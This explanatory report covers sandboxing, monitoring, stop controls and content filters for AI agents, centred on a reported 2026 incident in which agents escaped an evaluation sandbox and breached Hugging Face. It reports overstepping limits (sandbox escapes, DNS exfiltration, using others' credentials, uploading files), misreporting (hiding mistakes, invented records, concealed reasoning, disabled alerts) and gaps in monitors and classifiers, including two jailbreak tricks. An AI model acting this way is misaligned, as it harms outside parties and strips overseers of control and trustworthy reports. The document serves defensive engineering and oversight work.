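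Access rules can limit what a compromised agent does, even if they cannot recognise most attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory and tool use, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a firewall cannot detect a false instruction planted in the agent's memory, but it can block the connection that the instruction leads to. Containment is therefore useful even when the company does not know why the agent is misbehaving.

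The more serious problem is that firewalls, hypervisors and policy engines are also software, so a model that is good at finding software flaws may find flaws in them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents left the evaluation environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

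OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and assumed that it would keep the agents off the internet and that agents on separate tasks could not communicate. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. This service had internet access, and many runs used it with the same credential. It also had vulnerabilities that nobody knew about until the agents found them.

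OpenAI wanted to know the most the models could do, so it ran the evaluation without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. The monitors that read an agent's reasoning were not running either, although they flagged the activity when OpenAI replayed it later. Prevention therefore depended almost entirely on the sandbox and the network rules.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
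|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package service; around this time an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the package service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt package service |
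| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach |

The second escape went unnoticed for eleven days, and the alert came six days after the main intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI took almost eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access in May to understand what its agents were doing, although people saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what they saw as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the people in charge of the response on 5 July did not know how significant the communication between agents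 was.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June relies mainly on what OpenAI itself has reported.

In early July, staff blocked the weakness they had found, removed the shared credential from new runs and rebuilt the service. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses then failed. About a day and a half later another attempt succeeded, because the agents had found a different weakness. ONR requires equipment to be shown to work before it returns to service. That rule would have helped here only if staff had tested for unknown routes as well as the known one.

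After 20 July, OpenAI began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster (a group of linked computers), its database, its storage and the system that manages its containers. It removed the package service from the research environment, required every job there to run in a small virtual machine and initially blocked all outbound connections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are rights an account holds all the time and not just for one task. OpenAI then assessed jobs individually before letting them resume.

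### The containment OpenAI reported in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the environment that replaced the old one. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate each job from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Frontier models, the company's most capable, train without live internet access. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone", so it also monitors these models.

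OpenAI built what it calls an offline world, a stored and indexed copy of web pages, so that models can learn to browse without internet access during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also reports that agents may communicate only with other authorised agents.

The cluster is not fully sealed, because staff need some connections to run and monitor experiments. OpenAI had already reduced these connections after July, keeping some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set its own agents to attack these services, the agents found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access in almost every one. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network rules. A logging service accepts data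 from inside the boundary and often passes it outside, a risk that is easy to miss on an architecture diagram.

Attacking one's own systems in this way is called red-teaming, and OpenAI now does it continuously. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the models code and configuration details and had them work on isolated copies of its infrastructure. This makes the test stricter, because the models had more information than an ordinary intruder would.

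A statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), reports mixed results. The agents found escapes from virtual machines, unknown software vulnerabilities and a way to communicate through shared hardware. They found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from the monitors. That is a good result, but weaker than finding no route at all, and it depends partly on the monitors. Diario TI also reports that outside evaluators warned they had not verified all the fixes.

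Red-teaming of this kind is also limited because OpenAI can attack its containment only with models it already has, while the containment has to hold the next model, which may be better at finding flaws. OpenAI paused frontier training after a smaller escape in September and resumed it on 1 October with stronger containment, so by then it was acting as if the problem would recur.

An ordinary company cannot copy all of this, because its coding agent needs current packages and access to real repositories. OpenAI has the same difficulty once its own employees start using a model, which may then reach the wider internet, internal code and the company's messaging system. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that at this stage OpenAI relies more on the model's trained behaviour, system-level controls and monitoring.

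### What an inspector examines

An inspector should start by exporting the live settings of the identity system, policy engine and firewall and comparing them with what the company approved. OpenAI attributes many gaps to human error, or to several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Each change may look reasonable to its reviewer. In OpenAI's old environment, restrictions also varied from job to job, so an inspector who checked one job would have learned little about the others.

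Next, the inspector attempts forbidden connections from inside the sandbox. A script should try an address that is not on the list, the internal address for managing the cloud account, and another agent's run. It should then try to reach the same places through every service that the sandbox permits. These indirect attempts matter most. On 9 July, OpenAI's network rules refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service, a route that a script testing only direct connections would have missed.

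Testing a sandbox for a few minutes may not be enough to show whether a model can escape it. thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes a case where a model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox to publish results on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up.

An inspector can find unused privileges by comparing the rights an agent holds with those it has used over, say, three months. If the agent has worked on only one of its four repositories, the company should remove its access to the other three or explain why it needs them. This comparison can miss some excess privileges, because the agent may have used a right that it should never have had.

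The inspector lists every service that more than one run can reach, such as package stores, caches, logs and login systems. For each, someone has to establish whether one run can leave data there that another can read, whether the service has its own internet access, and whose credential it uses. OpenAI's package service would have failed all three checks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, in its September 2026 guidelines for training frontier models, recommends red-teaming every service a model could touch during training.

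Inspectors should also be slow to dismiss a weakness as harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which was already in public use. The center's experts first thought that the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. They later combined the two with a technique for hijacking the agent, creating an attack that worked about half the time.

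### Which components are principal

The ranking below applies the removal test to the imaginary company and its coding agent. It is a judgement, not a classification by OpenAI or a regulator.

| Component removed | What would follow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access rights | The agent could delete the customer database or alter any repository, and the firewall would not stop it | Principal for preventing damage to the company's own systems |
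| Outbound network rule | Code could send any file it can read to any address, or attack outsiders | Principal for keeping code and passwords inside and for protecting outsiders |
| Virtual machine | One kernel flaw could open the host machine and every other run on it | Principal for keeping runs apart |
| Container | The virtual machine would still hold the code | Supporting |
| Short expiry of tokens | A stolen token would work for longer, but with the same narrow rights | Supporting |

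A flaw in the package service can defeat the network rule, even though the service is not on the list because it is not a safeguard. Under ONR's draft principles, whatever stops such a flaw from spreading would belong in the higher class. The company could build and inspect the package service to the same standard as the firewall, or it could place a second, independent network rule between the service and the internet that allows access only to the sites that supply packages. The second option would probably take less work, because a short list of addresses is much easier to check than a large piece of software.

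How well a sandbox protects depends on the model inside it. The July agents ran without production safeguards, on tasks that were sometimes impossible, and the model behind most of the activity was an unusually capable prototype. A deployed coding agent that fixes bugs is much less likely to attack its sandbox. But if a company switches to a stronger model and changes nothing else, its sandbox may become less effective.

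## Monitoring and the power to stop the system

If an agent finds a hole in its sandbox, somebody has to notice and stop it before it does much damage. This takes a monitor that detects the problem, a person or program that decides what to do, and a control that interrupts the agent. A company may buy and staff these separately, but they are one safeguard, as in ONR's definition of a safety system, because an alert fulfils no safety function if nothing stops the agent. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop reports that the run continued until 4 July, by which time the agents had a permanent account on the package service.

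### The time budget

The safeguard works only if it acts before the harm happens:

time to detect + time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Response time starts at the agent's first forbidden action and has four stages. Detection ends when the monitor flags the action, alerting ends when the flag reaches someone who can act, decision ends when that person orders a stop, and stopping ends when the agent can do nothing more. The time to harm starts at the same action and ends when the damage becomes serious or irreversible.

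In this example, the coding agent starts looking for a way out of its sandbox so that it can publish the company's code. The time to harm is set at an hour, which is how long OpenAI's model needed to get past its sandbox and publish on GitHub. The company adopts four figures that OpenAI has given for its own systems: a check at least every 30 minutes, 15 minutes for an alert to reach staff, 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm, and 35 seconds to stop the model, rounded up here to a minute. OpenAI does not add these figures together, and the first is still a target. In the night column, an alert at 6 p.m. waits until staff arrive at 9 a.m.

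| Stage | Working hours | Night, without paging | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Alert | 15 min | 15 hours | None needed |
| Decide | 30 min | 30 min | None needed |
| Stop | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 76 min | About 16 hours | 31 min |
| Within the hour? | No | No | Yes |

The detection figure is a worst case. If the agent's first forbidden action comes at a random moment between two checks, it goes undetected for 15 minutes on average, and the working-hours total falls to 61 minutes, which is still slightly too long. Checking every five minutes would reduce the worst case to 51 minutes but use more computing power. An automatic pause saves more time, but it interrupts legitimate work whenever the monitor raises a false alarm.

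Better containment helps by lengthening the time to harm. If the agent needed three hours to break out, the company's daytime arrangements would be fast enough. A stronger model shortens that time. It may find the weakness in ten minutes, while the staff on call work no faster than before.

Some harms are too quick for this kind of monitoring. An agent with permission to delete a database may do so in a second, and a monitor that reads the record afterwards can only report the loss. To prevent such harms, the imaginary company needs narrow access rights or a monitor that checks each command before it runs. Its monitor does this, so a command it blocks does no harm, however long the check takes. But it checks commands one at a time, and OpenAI says that this is no longer enough to track what a model is trying to do over hours or days. One command might read a password file, another compress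 it, and a third, an hour later, add the result to a package. The company therefore also needs a slower monitor that reads the whole run.

### OpenAI's monitoring, stage by stage

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system for detecting misalignment, behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, such as deceiving people or acting without authorisation. The system covers training, evaluations, use by OpenAI's own staff and, in a modified form, some outside use. It has four layers, numbered from 0, followed by human responders. The first layer uses little enough computing power to run on a great deal of activity, and later layers use more on fewer cases.

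Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A language model computes numbers called activations as it works, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for particular patterns in them. Goodfire, a company that researches the inner workings of models, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking, which is earning a reward by cheating at a task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal. OpenAI sets its own probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.

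OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity that they don't flag. This sample will miss a single event 19 times out of 20, but if a model misbehaves in 60 separate pieces of activity, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The sample can also help OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss, provided the later layers detect the misbehaviour.

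Two kinds of work skip the probes and go straight to the next layer: internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its strongest models by rewarding them for good results. NDTV Profit attributes these exceptions to the probes' sensitivity.

Layer 1 is an AI model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For the two kinds of work that skip the probes, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once). An agent could do a lot between reviews, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

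If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent in layer 2 reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's available history, check the purpose of an evaluation and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. The purpose matters because a cybersecurity evaluation may require breaking into a computer. One type of investigator looks for security incidents that may need a response, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.

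Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other system records and previous incidents, so the system depends less on what the agent writes. For example, a transcript may show only that the agent ran a harmless-looking program, while the network log shows the program connected to an outside address. For work that skips layer 3, the security investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly.

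The most urgent alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. But OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms prevent it from paging people around the clock for everything. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Other alerts page people only during working hours, and alerts from internal Codex traffic page no one. So although OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic, work that triggers an alert there may continue for a long time unless it is paused automatically.

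OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security reports that, under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff are expected to pause the activity themselves if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An automatic timer is safer because it still works if the person on call is asleep.

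Outside customers get a different version, which covers the use of tools by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation and alert a business customer's security team, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It covers the Responses API but not the other programming interface, Chat Completions. The imaginary company should therefore find out which interface its agent uses and who would receive an alert before it counts its supplier's monitoring as a safeguard.

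### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the expanded system on the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene well before the models reached external services.

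This is a good result but weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI expanded the system after the breach, when its engineers already knew what kind of behaviour it had to catch. A single success also reveals little about the detection rate, since a monitor that catches only half of such escapes would pass a test like this half the time. Unlike a recording, a live agent might also change course if it suspected that somebody was watching.

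The replay also does not involve staff, so it cannot show that they would respond better than they did to the June alert. It probably works best as a routine check after changes to the monitor, because a new version that misses this known incident has a fault.

A real escape during training in September 2026 is better evidence, because it tested the whole safeguard. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes how an agent in a supposedly isolated environment exploited poor filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The agent used DNS queries to consult an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

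The rest of the response was much slower. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected". Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it manually about two and a half hours later.

Deciding and stopping therefore took almost nine-tenths of the total time, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. If the August rule applied to this run, staff should have paused it about two hours earlier. The run also lasted well over twice the hour allowed in the coding agent's example, so an agent trying to do serious damage might have had enough time.

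### The 35-second stop control

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, the service that authorises its research jobs and can stop them. Each job receives an identifier when it starts and sends that identifier with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, every engine refuses further requests from that job, whichever model the job requests.

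The refusal can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached, or stored temporarily, so that the engines don't need to request a new one each time. A permission granted just before the stop order may stay valid until the cache updates. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room sits in the serving infrastructure, where it can cut off the model output an agent needs for each new step. The inference engine can refuse a job's requests even if the job's own code contains a mistake or the agent has altered it. Staff can also stop one job without interrupting others on the same engine, which may make them less reluctant to use the control.

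OpenAI continuously sweeps its infrastructure for engines that lack Control Room or have it disabled, because such an engine would provide a way around the check.

The control stops the model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may continue after it loses access to model output. For example, a script that the coding agent started earlier could keep uploading files. The imaginary company would also have to shut down the virtual machine, cut its network connection and cancel the agent's token. The company's time to stop runs until the last of these steps has worked.

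The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to detect the problem and order the stop. If staff hesitated for two hours again, Control Room would do little to shorten the response. CIOL reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often the control has stopped jobs. Control Room covers only research infrastructure. Raj reports that OpenAI can already take down models that serve the public, but Diario TI notes that the company does not say how long this takes.

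A company that rents its model cannot change the inference engine, but it can get a similar effect by sending all the agent's requests through its own gateway, where it can refuse them. This works only if the agent has no access key that bypasses the gateway, so an inspector should look for one.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce output, known as inference compute. The increase varies a lot between training and evaluation workloads. If a company monitored half of its inference at that rate, its total inference compute would rise by about 10 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors, so its overall increase is unknown.

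At this price, a company will be tempted to monitor less activity or use a cheaper model as the reviewer. OpenAI found that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those based on two sibling models, Terra and Luna. This was partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. A company that switches to a cheaper reviewer should therefore adjust the instructions and measure detection again.

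### How a monitor degrades

A monitor cannot flag activity that never reaches it. If it catches 95 per cent of the dangerous actions it examines but examines only 90 per cent of the activity, it catches about 86 per cent overall, assuming that dangerous actions are spread evenly. They may not be, because an agent that discovers an unmonitored route could prefer it. An outside review found that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system may have missed about a tenth of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover.

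Even an agent that isn't trying to escape can stop the monitor's alerts from reaching people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. To prevent this, a company should not let the agent change where alerts go.

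False alarms wear down the people who answer them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose the coding agent completes 2,000 runs a week, the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, and one run a year is truly dangerous. Staff will receive about 1,040 false alarms a year and at most one real one, and they will probably start dismissing alerts without reading them carefully.

An investigating agent that dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms would reduce them to about one a week. This is a good reason to have several layers, but each layer can also dismiss a real case. If three layers each pass on 90 per cent of the real cases they receive, only about 73 per cent reach a person.

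Monitoring also becomes less reliable when a model's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI says its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

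Training can make misconduct harder to detect. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, an effect OpenAI has observed. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. This keeps the monitor more useful, but the model may still be rewarded for misconduct, so OpenAI needs other ways to discourage it. The monitoring also runs separately from training, so training does not wait for each investigation and the monitor usually finds problems after they have happened.

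### Planted cases and stop drills

A company can check whether a monitor still works by planting test cases, which are examples of dangerous behaviour that the monitor should flag. This is a form of proof test. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but its October account does not include detection rates.

The number of cases limits what the company can conclude. If the monitor catches all of n independent cases, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate for that kind of case is below about 3/n. Thirty cases without a miss therefore support a miss rate below 10 per cent, which is the bottom of ONR's Class 3. To claim less than 1 per cent, where Class 2 begins, the company needs about 300. If the monitor misses one, the company needs more cases to support the same claim.

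These figures are useful only if the planted cases resemble real ones, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respected warnings and in similar situations in real Codex use. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

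Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. One possible reason is that they misunderstood its purpose. They respected the warnings in 61 per cent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 23 per cent when they thought it tested their resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, a company cannot assume that tests understate how well a model behaves in real use, or even that test results are always wrong in the same direction.

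The monitor may be a language model too, and it might flag a planted transcript because it looks artificial. The company can reduce this risk by changing only a few steps of a real transcript. For each kind of work the agent performs, the company should insert the altered transcript where ordinary activity enters the system. If staff hand the transcript directly to the reviewer, the test will not reveal a gap in coverage.

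OpenAI also uses auditor agents, with a lot of computing power, to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors change the task, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI says provoking such failures also lets it test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them. Each of these failures would make a good planted case for the coding agent.

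Planted cases mostly test detection, so the company also needs timed stop drills. For example, a harmless agent run could imitate an escape without the on-call engineer knowing it is a drill. Somebody records when the monitor flags the run, when the alert arrives, when the engineer orders a stop and when the last process ends. The drill passes only if the total time is shorter than the time to harm. Some drills should happen at night, and at least one should shut down the authorisation service to check that the engines or the gateway refuse every request.

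A drill can also show whether the engineer knows they have the authority to stop the agent. If they have to find a manager first, that delay counts toward the time taken to decide, and an inspector who tests only the stop control will miss it.

### What the removal test shows

After-the-fact monitoring and the stop control are supporting safeguards for the goal "keep source code and passwords inside the company". The sandbox would still be in place without them, and many leaks would finish before anyone could respond. For the goal "limit the damage after an agent escapes", detecting the attack, deciding how to respond and interrupting it together form the principal safeguard, because the company has no other way to end an attack in progress.

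Of these safeguards, the stop control matters most, because an alarm can also come from a network tool or an outside victim, but even a perfect monitor is useless if nobody can stop the agent. The reviewing model is also a principal safeguard, because outside alarms often come too late. The probes are a supporting safeguard, and OpenAI already does without them for some of its most sensitive work. Comparison with network logs is also supporting, but it should become a principal safeguard if the agent's reasoning stops being informative. The on-call engineer is a principal safeguard unless the monitor can pause the agent automatically. With an automatic pause, the agent stays stopped if the engineer sleeps through an alert, so the only effect is a delay in its work.

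## Trained behaviour, content filters and human approval

Monitoring and a stop control limit the damage after an agent misbehaves. The model's training, the filters on its text and the engineer who approves its work are meant to act before then. Companies use all three widely, but people disagree about whether safety should ever mainly depend on them. Each relies on a model's or a person's judgement, which is harder to test than a firewall rule.

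### How trained behaviour works and fails

After its first round of training, a language model has broad abilities but no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes the usual methods in a report on safeguards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the developer rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. Another AI system can do some of the comparing, using written principles.

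This training gives the model a tendency, which can fail in several ways. The Forum notes that a model may comply with a request it would normally refuse if somebody rephrases it or splits it into steps. A few dozen harmful examples in later fine-tuning can undo the training. The rewards may also have taught the model something the developer did not intend. The Forum adds that the field lacks reliable ways to measure how well alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) has worked.

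Some failures happen without an attacker. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. During the training of the GPT-5.6 models, several instances put instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from the user. In another case, an unreleased model correctly answered a question about the sizes of lakes. When asked for a citation, it uploaded a file to the internet so that it had something to cite. A coding agent that uploaded files in this way could publish a company's source code while trying to help.

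Attackers can also keep trying. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, which is within the range of ONR's Class 3.

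Some newer models do much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned, in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model, and an attacker who adapted them to the target would probably do better. Still, the success rates differ about two-hundredfold, so a company that changes its model supplier may greatly strengthen or weaken this safeguard without changing any of its own settings.

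### How much credit alignment deserves

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that system designers should trust the AI component as little as possible. They take assurance to mean having good reasons to believe that a harmful failure will be very rare, say no more than one in a million demands. Testing alone cannot realistically show this, because by the 3/n rule for planted cases it would take about three million independent tests without a failure, all resembling real use and all on the same version of the model.

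Engineers normally make up the difference by understanding how a system works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its workings in enough detail. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore surround the model with simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. Engineers have long done much the same with bought-in software of uncertain quality, for instance in cars.

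They acknowledge that their approach is limited because a guard often needs AI itself to understand the situation, as when a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles. They suggest guarding such a guard with a simpler one, and so on until the last guard is a conventional system. For the coding agent, a firewall is a simple guard against forbidden connections, but no equally simple program can determine whether a code change is malicious.

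While training and testing a model, OpenAI depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI says alignment and system-level controls "become increasingly important" when employees and then customers start using the model. By then the model has been through more evaluations, and OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage.

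The model also has more access by then, and a sandbox cannot ensure that the model uses it well. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an example in which an agent with no network access inserts malicious code into Prettier, a code-formatting program installed in the project folder. Git, the tool that tracks changes, often ignores that part of the folder, so the engineer may not notice the insertion. If the engineer's editor runs Prettier whenever they save a file, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox.

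This example shows that the sandbox isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show that alignment is reliable enough to make up the difference. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that the company should add another simple guard, such as making the folder read-only. That would block this route, but somebody has to think of each route in advance. OpenAI's argument is strongest for harmful actions that nobody has thought of, because a well-aligned model might hold back even when no rule covers the action.

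The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum and OpenAI keeps its other layers of safeguards. In its September guidelines for reinforcement learning, OpenAI called safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it also acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The two sides therefore disagree about how much they can rely on alignment so far.

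A failure rate in real use would help settle this. Whenever the firewall refuses a connection that the agent had been told not to make, trained behaviour has failed and another safeguard has caught it. The company can count these failures from its own logs, but it also needs the number of runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". That number is worrying, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how much the models were used.

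A low failure rate would still not explain why the model behaves well. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors who may shed some light on this. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining these claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions.
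- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Clean results from red-teaming and internal use would be useful, but Bloomfield and Rushby would still regard them as a form of testing. The claim about training incentives comes closer to an explanation, as does the work of another assessor, Goodfire, which will analyse what happens inside models during training. If such an analysis correctly predicted how several successive models would act in unfamiliar situations, the main objection to crediting alignment would be much weaker. A confirmed case of subversion in ordinary internal use would be a strong reason not to credit alignment.

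The assessors' access may limit what they can establish. thezvi points out that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### How content filters work

A typical content filter has two classifiers. The input classifier scores a request before the model answers, and the output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. If either score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer.

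The developer chooses the classifier's threshold. A lower threshold lets less harm through but blocks more innocent requests. A larger classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but it uses more computing power and may slow the answer. The Frontier Model Forum describes probes as the cheapest kind of classifier, while a general language model instructed to look for harm is easy to set up but expensive to run on heavy traffic. Attackers can get past such a model by dividing a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

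### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic published its first constitutional classifiers in 2025. It trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules are mainly concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also used 23.7 per cent more computing power and refused an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless queries.

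Attackers later found two ways past the classifiers. One was to scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, which got past the input classifier. The other was to have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which made the answer appear harmless to an output classifier that processed it without the question. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent normally, but 49 per cent under one such attack and 32 per cent under another.

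Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's most recent design. A probe checks every exchange while the model is writing. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the result is too high. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with the older design and two intermediate ones:

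| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

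A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The saving in computing power is large and convincing. The fall in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073 per cent in the new comparison.

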